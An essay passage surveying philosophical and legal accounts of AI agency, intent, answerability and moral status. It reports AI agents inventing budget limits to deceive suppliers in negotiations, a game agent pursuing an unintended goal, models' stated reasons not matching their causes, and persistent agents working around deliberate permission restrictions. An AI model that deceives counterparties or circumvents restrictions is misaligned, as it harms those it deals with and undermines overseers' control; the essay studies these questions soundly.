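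Butlin thinks Dretske's theory still counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets Dretske's conditions because it learned to label pictures of pandas as pandas, but it pursues no goal. During its training, the label it gave to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. By contrast, a program that learns to play Atari video games from the score has to learn to make a move that earns nothing now because of the large score it may make possible later. For Butlin, a system is an agent only if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later.

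This excludes some systems that look like good candidates. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A system that only chooses between a lever for food and a lever for water is not an agent either, because its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next.

If someone recorded every move of the Atari player and trained a second network to imitate it, the two would play identically. Butlin would count only the original as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to later results. He accepts this consequence, the oddest of his view, and argues that an account based on what happens just before an output would have trouble separating AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning at that point. An account based on present structure alone would give the original and a structurally identical copy the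 same status. Butlin's view is better at explaining why a program came to behave as it does, but a program's history does not help predict its next move once its present workings are known.

In 2022 Butlin judged that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents, because they could not learn to exploit the effects of their outputs. During training, those outputs had no effect on what the models read next. He said that learning to do so would require training in which outputs change later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences. Developers now provide both when they reward a model for completing a task over many steps, with each command changing what the model sees next. By Butlin's conditions, a language model trained this way probably qualifies as an agent, and so might a chatbot rewarded for whole conversations.

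Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that search forward with a model may reasonably be said to act for reasons. A chess program that moves its rook because the move leads to checkmate represents a fact that counts in favour of the move, given its goal. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only goal-directed control. The brain also represents likely results when it guides a hand to a cup, yet the person can neither inspect that calculation nor approve of it. Dung therefore looks for beliefs that belong to the whole system and an ability to reflect on reasons and endorse or reject them. The two philosophers can agree on how the chess program calculates its move and still disagree about what acting for a reason requires, as Korsgaard's readers do about chimpanzees.

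### A profile instead of a verdict

Dung's own proposal is to stop asking for a yes or no. He describes a system by five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness, which in its minimal form means seeking out or maintaining some state in varied conditions.
- Autonomy, or getting started without someone's prompting and relying on what one has learned.
- Efficacy, or changing the world without someone else carrying out the change.
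- Planning, which includes a learned sensitivity to the fact that one result is useful for reaching another.
- Intentionality, or acting for reasons in Dung's demanding sense.

Having a goal is a precondition for the other features of agency. Dung excludes pocket calculators because, although they give correct answers, they don't work towards any particular state. A thermostat does, since it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. It also works unprompted and heats the room itself. ChatGPT as Dung describes it did nothing until someone wrote to it, and it produced only text for a person to act on. The thermostat therefore has more autonomy and efficacy, at least in their minimal forms, though it doesn't learn, plan or act for reasons.

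That result is acceptable if agency is a profile, because one system can score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. The Atari player shows goal-directedness, autonomy and minimal planning, but has little efficacy because it affects only a virtual world. A current language model agent differs from the early chatbot on several dimensions, since it can run commands, change files and keep working for hours after one instruction. Intentionality is hard to score because the agent can write an assessment of its own reasons, but the experiments on written reasoning found that such text may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

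The scheme has drawbacks. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have reduced agency because they lack efficacy, even though they may score highly on everything else. Minimal autonomy is also easy to add. If a developer set a timer to prompt a chatbot every morning, the chatbot would score higher on this dimension without any change to the model, so autonomy in this sense partly measures how people have set a system up.

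### Modelling one's own acts

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, defines agency by a single essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. Such a model represents what would happen if the system did something it may never do. The definition is meant to cover both natural and artificial systems.

The newer definition nearly reverses Butlin's verdicts on game-playing programs. A chess program that searches using rules supplied by its programmer works out the consequences of thousands of moves it never makes, so it seems to have the essential property. Butlin excludes it because it hasn't learned. The Atari player learns which moves lead to higher scores without being given any way to predict their results, so it meets Butlin's criteria but may fail the newer definition. It would meet that definition only if it had built its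 own predictive model during training, as the Sokoban network did.

A thermostat fails on both accounts. Language models are harder to judge, because a model can write "if I delete this file, the program will not start" without that prediction influencing what it does. The tests already described, such as changing the prediction and checking whether the action changes, would help to decide whether a given language model agent acts on its predictions.

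### Beliefs and desires

Another approach is to check whether AI systems meet the criteria of existing theories of the mind. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They answer yes to the first part. Part of the evidence comes from a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The researchers had left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on those, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised games.

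A chatbot on its own only produces text, so whether it acts depends on whether its replies are stable enough that pursuit of a goal explains them best. Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion, finding models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), an article about Goldstein's research, gives the answer "No, not yet".

The case for agency is stronger with language model agents. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses characters in a simulated town called Smallville. A program stores each character's observations, goals and plans as sentences, and a language model uses them to decide what the character does. One character's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other residents, asked what they would like to do and adjusted her plans.

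Many philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Others, including Davidson and Dennett, ask whether treating a system as rational makes sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner meets both standards, since little else unifies her conversations. They also discuss theories in which having a belief or desire is partly a matter of tending to have certain conscious experiences. In the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, a machine without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer.

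The worry about simple devices also applies to this view, since a careless version of it would attribute beliefs to a thermometer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Dennett's answer, which also excludes thermostats because a thermostat's wiring diagram explains its behaviour without any reference to desires.

The party is weaker evidence of agency than it looks, because the underlying model had been given a description of this character as planning a party and might have been continuing a story about a party planner. An experimenter could apply the test for intention by telling her that a neighbour has already arranged the party. If she kept sending invitations, the goal would explain less of her behaviour than it seems to.

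The table applies the three single-property standards to the examples.

| Standard | Thermostat | Atari player | Chess program with supplied rules | Chatbot | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned to act for later results | No | Yes | No | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |
| Models the results of its possible acts | No | Not by design | Yes | Uncertain | Likely in some tasks |
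| Beliefs and desires explain it better than its design does | No | Arguably | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |

No system meets every standard beyond doubt, and the thermostat meets none.

A system may not be an agent even if beliefs and desires explain its behaviour in one conversation. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at one purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about language model agents. They argue that these systems inherit the faults of their underlying models, such as inventing facts and giving way to manipulative prompts, although people assume that the systems can keep coherent goals across contexts. Perrier and Bennett conclude that nobody should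 treat them as normal agents.

AI systems do contradict themselves and abandon goals, but these faults come in degrees, and people have them too. Language model agents have become much better at long tasks since early 2025, which would be difficult if they regularly lost track of their goals partway through. This improvement doesn't show that they are consistent across different prompts, since a system can pursue one goal steadily throughout a long task and adopt the opposite goal when someone rewords the request.

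### A living body

A bacterium that swims towards sugar is keeping itself alive, and it will die if it fails too often. Philosophers in the enactive tradition, who explain minds through the activity of living bodies, think goals come from this need for self-maintenance. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms.

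The argument against AI agency is that a system can have goals only if things can go well or badly for it, and that this is possible only if it has to keep itself going. A language model does not produce or repair its own parts, and it carries on unchanged whether it solves a problem or fails. On this argument, its successes and failures matter only to its users, so it has no goals of its own.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, examine the architecture of language models in detail and look for a position between inflated and deflated accounts of them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) makes the more general claim, in its title, that agency is "fundamentally not computational". If that is right, a game-playing program fails to be an agent for the same reason a thermostat does, and no improvement in software would make it one.

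Dung replies that an account of agency should not rule out other materials and origins in advance. He argues that it would be implausible to deny agency to a machine that behaved and functioned just as a human does. An enactivist can answer that a machine would not function just as a human does unless it also maintained itself.

The weak point in the enactivist argument is the step from "nothing is at stake for the system" to "the system has no goals". A woman who spends her evenings restoring an old clock has a goal that does nothing for her survival. Enactivists can say that she could not have this goal unless she were alive, but this shows only that goals in animals arose from self-maintenance, not that any state which selects acts by their results needs the same support. Engineers could also make an AI agent earn money to pay for its own computing and switch it off when the money ran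 out, so that failure would threaten its existence. Enactivists could still object that the agent did not build its own parts, but they would have to explain why that matters to whether it pursues the money.

Tomasello's account of agents as feedback control systems also starts from biology but is less restrictive. A thermostat uses feedback but does not choose among ways of heating the room. A chatbot that gives one answer gets no feedback on the answer's effects. A language model agent that runs a program, detects that it has crashed and tries another repair at least looks like an agent on this account.

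Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, recommends that AI researchers study how biological agents evolved. In his sequence, language comes last, after simpler forms of agency. Developers of language models instead started with language and connected the models to tools and tasks later. This is a reason to expect gaps in abilities that animals acquired early, such as keeping track of a changing situation, but it does not show that a system must follow the animal order to become an agent.

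### Playing a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested that people should describe chatbots as playing characters, much as an actor can play Macbeth without wishing to be king. They used the example of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says that it is thinking of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names something. If the player generates the last reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. It had apparently not settled on any object, so saying that it was thinking of one was part of playing its character.

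The objection to agency is that a character's goals don't seem to belong to the model if a few sentences in the prompt can add or remove them.

The objection that a language model is only playing a character is a serious one to taking a chatbot's statements about itself at face value. It is weaker against a language model agent whose outputs have effects. An actor playing a burglar who carries real jewels out of a real house has still taken them, and a model playing a programmer still changes actual files. The running system selects acts that lead towards the goal, even if one prefers to assign that goal to the character rather than the model.

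Models do sometimes settle on something in advance. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line that ended in that word. A model with private space for reasoning can also write down its object at the start of twenty questions and keep to it. Researchers can measure how far a model's tendencies persist when its character changes. If a model refused dangerous requests in every role, for example, it would be hard to attribute the refusal to any one character.

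In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) move away entirely from treating AI models as agents. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a related suggestion, that a language model is more like a library than a speaker. The comparison suits a model that retrieves and recombines what people have written. It suits a language model agent less well, because such an agent, unlike a library, can try another approach when its first attempt fails.

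### Goals that came from someone else

Some critics argue instead that AI systems are not agents because they lack independence. They say that an AI agent may choose subgoals, but that these mean nothing apart from the goals humans set for it. For example, if a developer asks an agent to make a program run faster, the agent may decide to measure which part is slow. That measurement has a point only because the developer wanted a faster program.

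Applied to subgoals, this argument would also rule out ordinary human goals. A teacher may renew her passport only because she is going to Lisbon, but nobody concludes that renewing it isn't her goal. Subgoals depend on further goals in every planner, so the argument has to be about where the final goals come from.

People, like AI systems, do not choose all their final goals. Thirst and an interest in other people come from evolution, and many tastes come from upbringing. A critic may answer that evolution intended nothing, while a developer deliberately sets an AI system's task. But parents sometimes deliberately raise a child to love the violin, and if she grows up loving it, the love is still her own. A designer's intention explains where a goal came from, but not whether it now controls behaviour. An experimenter can test that by moving the cheese, or by providing the outcome whatever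 the subject does, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

The comparison with employees is less exact. An accountant who prepares a client's tax return is plainly an agent, even though someone else assigned her the goal. But she took the job for her own reasons, such as paying her rent, and she could refuse or resign. A language model agent may have nothing comparable to weigh against its task. The closest equivalent is a trained tendency to refuse some requests, which can override an instruction. Critics can reply that developers put that tendency there too, but this returns to the question of whether the origin of a system's goals matters to its agency.

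A system may also pursue a different goal from the one people tried to give it. The CoinRun program, for example, ran past the coin its developers wanted it to collect and continued to the end of the level. Humans designed the training that produced this tendency, but they did not choose what the tendency would be.

*Desire homuncularism* offers a different reason to doubt that an AI system's goals are its own. It contrasts a stereotypical company, which goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, with a volunteer club, whose goals shift as members join or leave because they are made up of what the members want. On this view, a genuine mind's goals must likewise be made up of what its parts want, and not merely served by those parts.

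A language model agent often resembles a company in that its operator can replace a search tool or even the underlying model without changing the assigned task. But a person who receives an artificial hip also keeps her goals, and it isn't obvious that any single nerve cell wants anything. The comparison is useful for asking how closely a system's parts and goals depend on each other, though close dependence seems too strict a condition for having goals at all.

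The argument from independence remains useful only as a set of tests. An experimenter can withdraw the assigned task and see whether the agent continues, give it good evidence that the task is pointless and see whether it objects, or leave it free to choose.

### What models choose when nobody sets the goal

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tried the last of these in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, comparing 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions as a goal and tried to make it by choosing ingredients in the right order. Some potions took two ingredients and others took four. A random guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right for the short recipes and 1 in 24 for the long ones. Some recipes shared hidden parts, so learning one could help with another.

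Players could choose freely on 144 turns. They then took a surprise test on every recipe, plus two new ones that they could work out from the others. People received no extra reward for learning, so any effort to master the potions was mostly voluntary.

People made the potion they had chosen on 40 per cent of turns, with large differences between individuals. They spread their choices widely, often testing recipes in a systematic order and later rehearsing the ones they knew. In the test, they got 64 per cent of the familiar recipes right and 15 per cent of the new ones.

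During the free turns, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to choose easy potions and repeat what already worked. They succeeded more often than people in those turns but did much worse in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, although it improved when the researchers changed the game to one about learning acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, also failed to match people's choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, learned nearly all the familiar recipes and resembled people in how often it chose easy goals or repeated a goal, though its choices were less varied overall.

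Asking models to reason step by step or to act as a human participant changed some results but did not remove the differences. The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play the version made for people through a computer screen, and they reached the same overall conclusion.

The experiment is good evidence that these models are poor stand-ins for people in choosing which goals to pursue. Molinaro and colleagues designed it to test this, and they point out that matching human choices is not always desirable. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model has goals of its own. A person who keeps succeeding at the same easy task all afternoon is still making a choice, even if most people would choose differently. The models picked from a menu because a prompt told them to, just as the people did because an experimenter asked them to. The 50 runs of each model varied less than the 175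 people did, as one would expect if the runs are more like one player starting afresh each time than like 50 different players.

A more telling result for independence might be that several models, unlike people, favoured the first potion on the list. If shuffling the list changed a model's choice, its supposed preference would be a response to the potion's position rather than to what the potion is, much like a mouse's habit of turning left.

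### Which disputes are about facts

Two people may know exactly how a program works and what it will do, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Butlin and Davoody Beni could disagree in this way about the chess program with supplied rules. Further experiments on the program would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the word "agent" should apply to. Similarly, Schwitzgebel observes in TIME that whether people think minds are rare or common is often related to how they define "mind".

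Some definitions are still better than others. Dung allows that his account might describe the real nature of agency or might just be a useful tool for comparing systems. Davoody Beni claims more boldly that modelling one's acts is "super-explanatory", meaning that it accounts for the other features of agents. Chemists define gold by its atomic number instead of its colour for a similar reason, since the atomic number explains the colour and much else. If modelling one's acts explained why some systems cope with changed mazes, drop devalued goals and recover from mistakes, that would be a good reason to reserve the word "agent" for those systems. So far the evidence is mixed. A system with a successor representation can stop pursuing a devalued outcome without working through what each act leads to, so at least one of these abilities has more than one source.

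Where to draw the boundary of the system is also partly a choice. David Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. For a language model agent, someone has to decide whether to assess the model alone, the model with its tools and memory, or all of these plus the person giving instructions. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual. Once people agree on a boundary, though, how well the system inside it steers towards an outcome is a matter of fact.

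List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. The answer then depends on evidence, much of which researchers can obtain. They can test whether a chatbot's replies promote the same ends when the wording changes, whether a tendency persists when its character changes, and whether an agent stops when its operator no longer wants the result.

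The argument that agency requires a living body can be a decision about language or a prediction. If someone uses "agent" only for things that maintain themselves, they have decided how to use the word, and no machine's performance will count against that decision. The argument is a prediction if they think that a machine without a living body will be unable to do certain things, and to test it they would have to name one of those things before a machine attempts it.

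## What the attribution decides in law and ethics

Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to buy office chairs as cheaply as it can. The agent invents a budget limit, and the supplier believes it and lowers the price. The supplier wants to know whether the firm is liable for the lie. A prosecutor wants to know whether anyone committed fraud, and the developer wants to know whether the agent will bluff again. Someone concerned about AI welfare might ask whether switching the agent off would wrong it. These questions depend on different facts, so deciding in general whether the system is an agent wouldn't help much with any of them.

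### How courts decide what someone intended

Judges and juries can't observe intentions, so they infer them from what people said and did. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed that he was joking. The court rejected this defence because it judged his intention by what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer.

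"Intent" also means different things in different areas of law. In American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, people intend a harm if they know it is substantially certain to result. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money. If he knows the fire will reach Alice's car, he intends to destroy the car under tort law, but not under Ward and colleagues' definition.

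Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. They may treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, or combine what several employees knew. If one employee knows that a valve is faulty and another knows that the tank behind it will be full tomorrow, a court might find that the company knew both. Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction, which courts accept because they need to hold powerful organisations to account.

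### Gervais and Nay's five factors

Gervais, a law professor, and Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, propose a similar approach to AI. A court could treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the people or firms behind it responsible. The system would not become a legal person, and the court would not have to decide whether it was conscious. Five factors would guide the decision:

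| Factor | What a court would consider | The chair-buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far the system went beyond its instructions | Nobody told it to invent a budget limit |
| Goal persistence | Whether it adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective | It tries a new tactic when the supplier refuses a discount |
| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design leads people to trust it | It presents itself as an experienced buyer |
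| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour | Its developer can't say what led to the bluff |
| Deployment context | Whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people | The risk is low, but would be higher if it sold loans to teenagers |

Under this proposal, the case against a firm is stronger if its agent acted on its own initiative. American agency law already works this way for human agents. A firm that gives a human buyer wide discretion generally bears the risk of how the buyer uses it, including lies told within the scope of the job. The supplier could therefore have a claim even if nobody at the firm planned the bluff.

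A law firm's commentary on Mondaq notes that these factors are not yet a recognised legal test, but it describes several developments that also emphasise human responsibility. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, an American court let several claims proceed on allegations about the product's design and foreseeable harm, without needing to decide whether the chatbot was conscious. A California law signed in October 2025 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

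Criminal law is harder, because punishment ordinarily requires a guilty mind, and Gervais and Nay refuse to attribute one to a machine. They would ask whether a person or firm was reckless, that is, consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In 100 simulated negotiations over software licences, Gervais and Nay found that AI agents made up budget limits although their instructions had not suggested it. A firm that knows of such results and deploys an agent without safeguards can't easily claim to be surprised by a similar lie. Refusing to test the agent may not protect the firm either, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

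Others would give AI systems some legal standing. Brensing (2026) proposes a form of legal personhood based on cooperation between humans and artificial actors, and is developing a pilot using EU limited companies. Shruti Rajagopalan disagrees in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted in law through human officeholders, whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that position. This is also a problem for Gervais and Nay, because attributing an agent's conduct to a firm helps the supplier only if someone can find the firm.

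### Why legal intent is not a finding about a mind

If a company offers the same chatbot to adults as a writing aid and to lonely teenagers as a companion, a court applying the fifth factor could more readily treat the chatbot's conduct as intentional in the second case. A system's opacity can also change while its behaviour stays the same, since better research tools could make the system easier to explain. These factors are good reasons for deciding who should pay for harm, but they have little to do with whether the system has intentions. Gervais and Nay accept this, and add that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

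Goal persistence looks more like evidence about a mind. To test it, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, then caused problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched goals, even when it gave up, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when it faced all four types of problem together. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs had become impossible, so the agent tried something completely different, such as another programming language.

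This is good evidence of persistence. But Gervais and Nay do not report checking whether the agent would stop if it learned that a working server already existed, so the trials don't show whether the agent was pursuing a working server or following a trained tendency to finish coding tasks. Independent replication is especially important because an AI coding system, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and carried out the first evaluation with little human guidance.

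Persistence is also weaker evidence of purpose in a machine than in a person. If a burglar finds the door locked and tries a window, jurors can infer what he wants partly because they already know that people want things and what they usually want. They have no such background knowledge about an AI agent. Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* reports that the average "intentionality score" of Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6. Norm Ai has a commercial interest in legal AI, and its scores concern the behaviour from which courts infer intent. The models could therefore score higher by acting more like people with intentions, whether or not they have intentions themselves.

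Other legal writers limit what they claim. *How to Count AIs*, which proposes a way to identify AI agents and hold them liable, uses words like "want" only "in a purely behaviorist sense". Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call their concept a legal fiction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people readily see intentions even in simple non-human things that behave in certain ways, so an attribution may reflect the observer's tendencies more than the system's abilities. A judge can hold a firm liable for its agent's false statement without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive, so nobody should cite the judgment as evidence that it did.

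### Who can answer for an act

A dog that steals a roast from the kitchen has a goal, and might pass every test of goal-directed action. Its owner may scold it to stop it doing so again, but nobody expects the dog to justify the theft. Someone is answerable for an act when others can fairly demand a justification from them and criticise them if it is poor. If an animal injures someone, courts generally make the owner or keeper pay without considering whether the animal had a guilty mind.

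Philosophers usually think animals lack the ability Korsgaard emphasised, which is to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a good reason to act. This ability makes adults answerable even for their habits. A small child doesn't have it yet, but still has rights. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction in law, where a newborn is a legal person but lacks an adult's ability to create or change rights and duties through its actions.

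An AI system may be a better candidate than a dog for being held answerable, even if the system feels nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency requires the capacity to act, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. In her view, none of these requires consciousness, so an entity without it could be morally responsible.

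Language models can state reasons for their actions, but these may not be the reasons they acted on. Suppose an AI agent refuses to send a patient's medical records to an employer and explains that the patient has not consented. An experimenter can test this explanation by adding the patient's consent and seeing whether the agent sends the records. She can also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name or the order of the documents. If the decision depends on consent and not on those details, the agent is responding to the reason it gave. If it refuses even when the patient consents, its explanation was probably just a plausible thing to write.

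An agent could pass this test without moral understanding if it had learned a simple link between consent and disclosure. The experimenter could try cases that the link doesn't cover, such as a patient who consented under threat or an unconscious patient whose doctor urgently needs the records. An agent that handled many unfamiliar cases well, and changed its decisions in response to good criticism but not to mere pressure, would come close to meeting the condition. A model's written reasons don't always match what produced its answer, so fluent explanations alone are poor evidence that it meets the condition. People invent explanations too, but a person who does so has usually shown on many other occasions that reasons can change what she does.

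Gervais and Nay raise a different objection to machine guilt, that an AI system cannot be punished, deterred or shamed. This is a strong argument against prosecuting one but a weaker argument against answerability, because a person who feels no shame can still owe others an explanation. The lack of continuity between conversations is a more serious difficulty. If a system accepts a criticism in one conversation and starts the next with no trace of it, the criticism has changed nothing, and it would be more useful to demand better reasons from the developer.

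### Moral status with or without feeling

A newborn can't be held responsible for anything, but it would be wrong to hurt it. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can have duties towards it. On the most widely held view, sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, gives a being this status.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that agency might also be enough. Their argument has two premises:

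1. There is a realistic possibility that robust agency is sufficient for moral status.
2. There is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have robust agency in the near future.

They conclude that AI companies should start taking inexpensive, proportionate precautions. Neither premise has to be more likely true than false for the argument to work. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that agency is enough for a system to matter morally, and a 30 per cent chance that a particular system would have it. They would put the chance that the system matters for this reason at 9 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but a risk of that size could be serious if a company ran millions of copies of the system.

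Long, Sebo and colleagues use the term "robust agency" for systems that at least act on beliefs, desires and intentions, which is more than a thermostat does when it maintains a temperature. A more complex agent can also endorse or reject its own desires, and at the highest level it can judge whether they are justified and adopt principles.

The main argument for the simplest form is that a life goes better when desires are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated, whether or not anyone feels the difference. Some philosophers believe, for example, that people can be harmed after death, as when a family ignores someone's last wishes. If harm doesn't have to be felt, it might be possible to harm an AI system that has desires but feels nothing. For the highest level, Long, Sebo and colleagues appeal to Immanuel Kant's idea that rational agents deserve respect, but they acknowledge that some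 of Kant's followers, including Korsgaard, now base moral status on sentience.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that an AI agent could have wellbeing without consciousness. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit describes and criticises one of their thought experiments, which begins with a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. If its satisfied desires do it no good, adding one unchanging experience of a blank white field wouldn't seem to help. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think adding a constant mild pleasure wouldn't help either, so they doubt that consciousness is a separate condition for wellbeing.

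Veit replies that the constant pleasure is unconnected to what the being wants. If the being felt satisfaction whenever it achieved something it wanted, its successes would plausibly benefit it. He adds that an orchid can be healthy, and that health is arguably good to have, but that this doesn't give the orchid wellbeing. Wellbeing requires a subject for whom things can go well, and in his view only a sentient being can be one.

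The reply works against the thought experiment, but it shows only that felt satisfaction can make success matter, not that feeling is necessary. Defenders of agency can accept this and add that a system with desires and plans is much more like a subject than an orchid is. People's intuitions still differ on whether it is bad for a being to fail to get what it wants if the failure never feels like anything, and no test of planning or goal-directedness can settle the question.

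*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) defines sentientism as the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient. On this view, an animal that suffers when injured has a moral claim on people even if it only reacts to its surroundings, and a machine that plans years ahead has none if it feels nothing. Tests of planning would rank the machine above the animal. They are the wrong tests of moral status on this view, because an animal that fails to plan, or acts only from habit, may still be in pain.

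Agency theorists don't have to deny that the suffering animal matters. In *Agential value*, Delon treats agency as an additional source of moral status, sufficient on its own. Someone with this view would still need to explain how to compare the animal's pain with the planner's frustrated goals. Dung suggests, without committing to the view, that the ability to plan could be especially relevant to whether killing a being is wrong, because death frustrates its long-term goals. That wouldn't show that those goals matter morally.

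Mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. Long, Sebo and colleagues warn that people who wrongly treat AI systems as having interests could divert resources from humans and animals, or give political power to systems that use it against humans. People who wrongly treat the systems as objects could harm enormous numbers of them. These risks are a much better argument for precautions that take few resources than for giving AI systems extensive rights.

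### Predicting what a system will do next

The developer of the chair-buying agent can prepare for its next negotiation without deciding whether the agent deserves blame or concern. She needs to know what it will do if a supplier refuses to lower the price, or if the firm no longer needs chairs. If "goal" has only Dung's minimal sense, saying that the agent "wants cheap chairs" is a prediction that it will look for another way to get them when the first fails.

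The prediction may be wrong in ways that matter to the firm. If the agent has learned to look for the lowest listed price, it will seem to be saving money until a supplier offers cheap chairs with a high delivery charge. The developer can test for this by giving the agent a choice between two suppliers, one with the lower listed price and the other with the lower total cost. She would learn which of these the agent pursues, and could correct the problem without knowing whether it has desires in any deeper sense.

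Gervais and Nay's server trials are more useful for this purpose than as evidence about a mind, though 50 trials can't rule out occasional failures. If the agent switched goals in 6 per cent of such tasks, the chance of seeing no switch in 50 independent trials would be:

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

A firm that planned to run the agent thousands of times would therefore need to test it in many more trials, on problems like those the agent would meet in practice.

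Persistence is also not always desirable. One of the problems in the server trials was a file permission error, which can be a technical fault or a sign that someone has deliberately denied access. An agent that finds a way around every such error will complete more tasks but also break more rules. Before deploying one, a developer needs to test whether it stops at a deliberate restriction and gives up the task when told to.

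Dung thinks several dimensions of agency affect how dangerous a system could become, including how far ahead it can plan and whether it can act without human help. He finds the role of reflection less clear. A system that can question its own goals might be harder to predict, because it could abandon the goal its developers had tested, but it might also be less likely to pursue a harmful goal single-mindedly. So even a developer who cares only about prediction may have to find out whether the system can revise its goals, and what leads it to do so.
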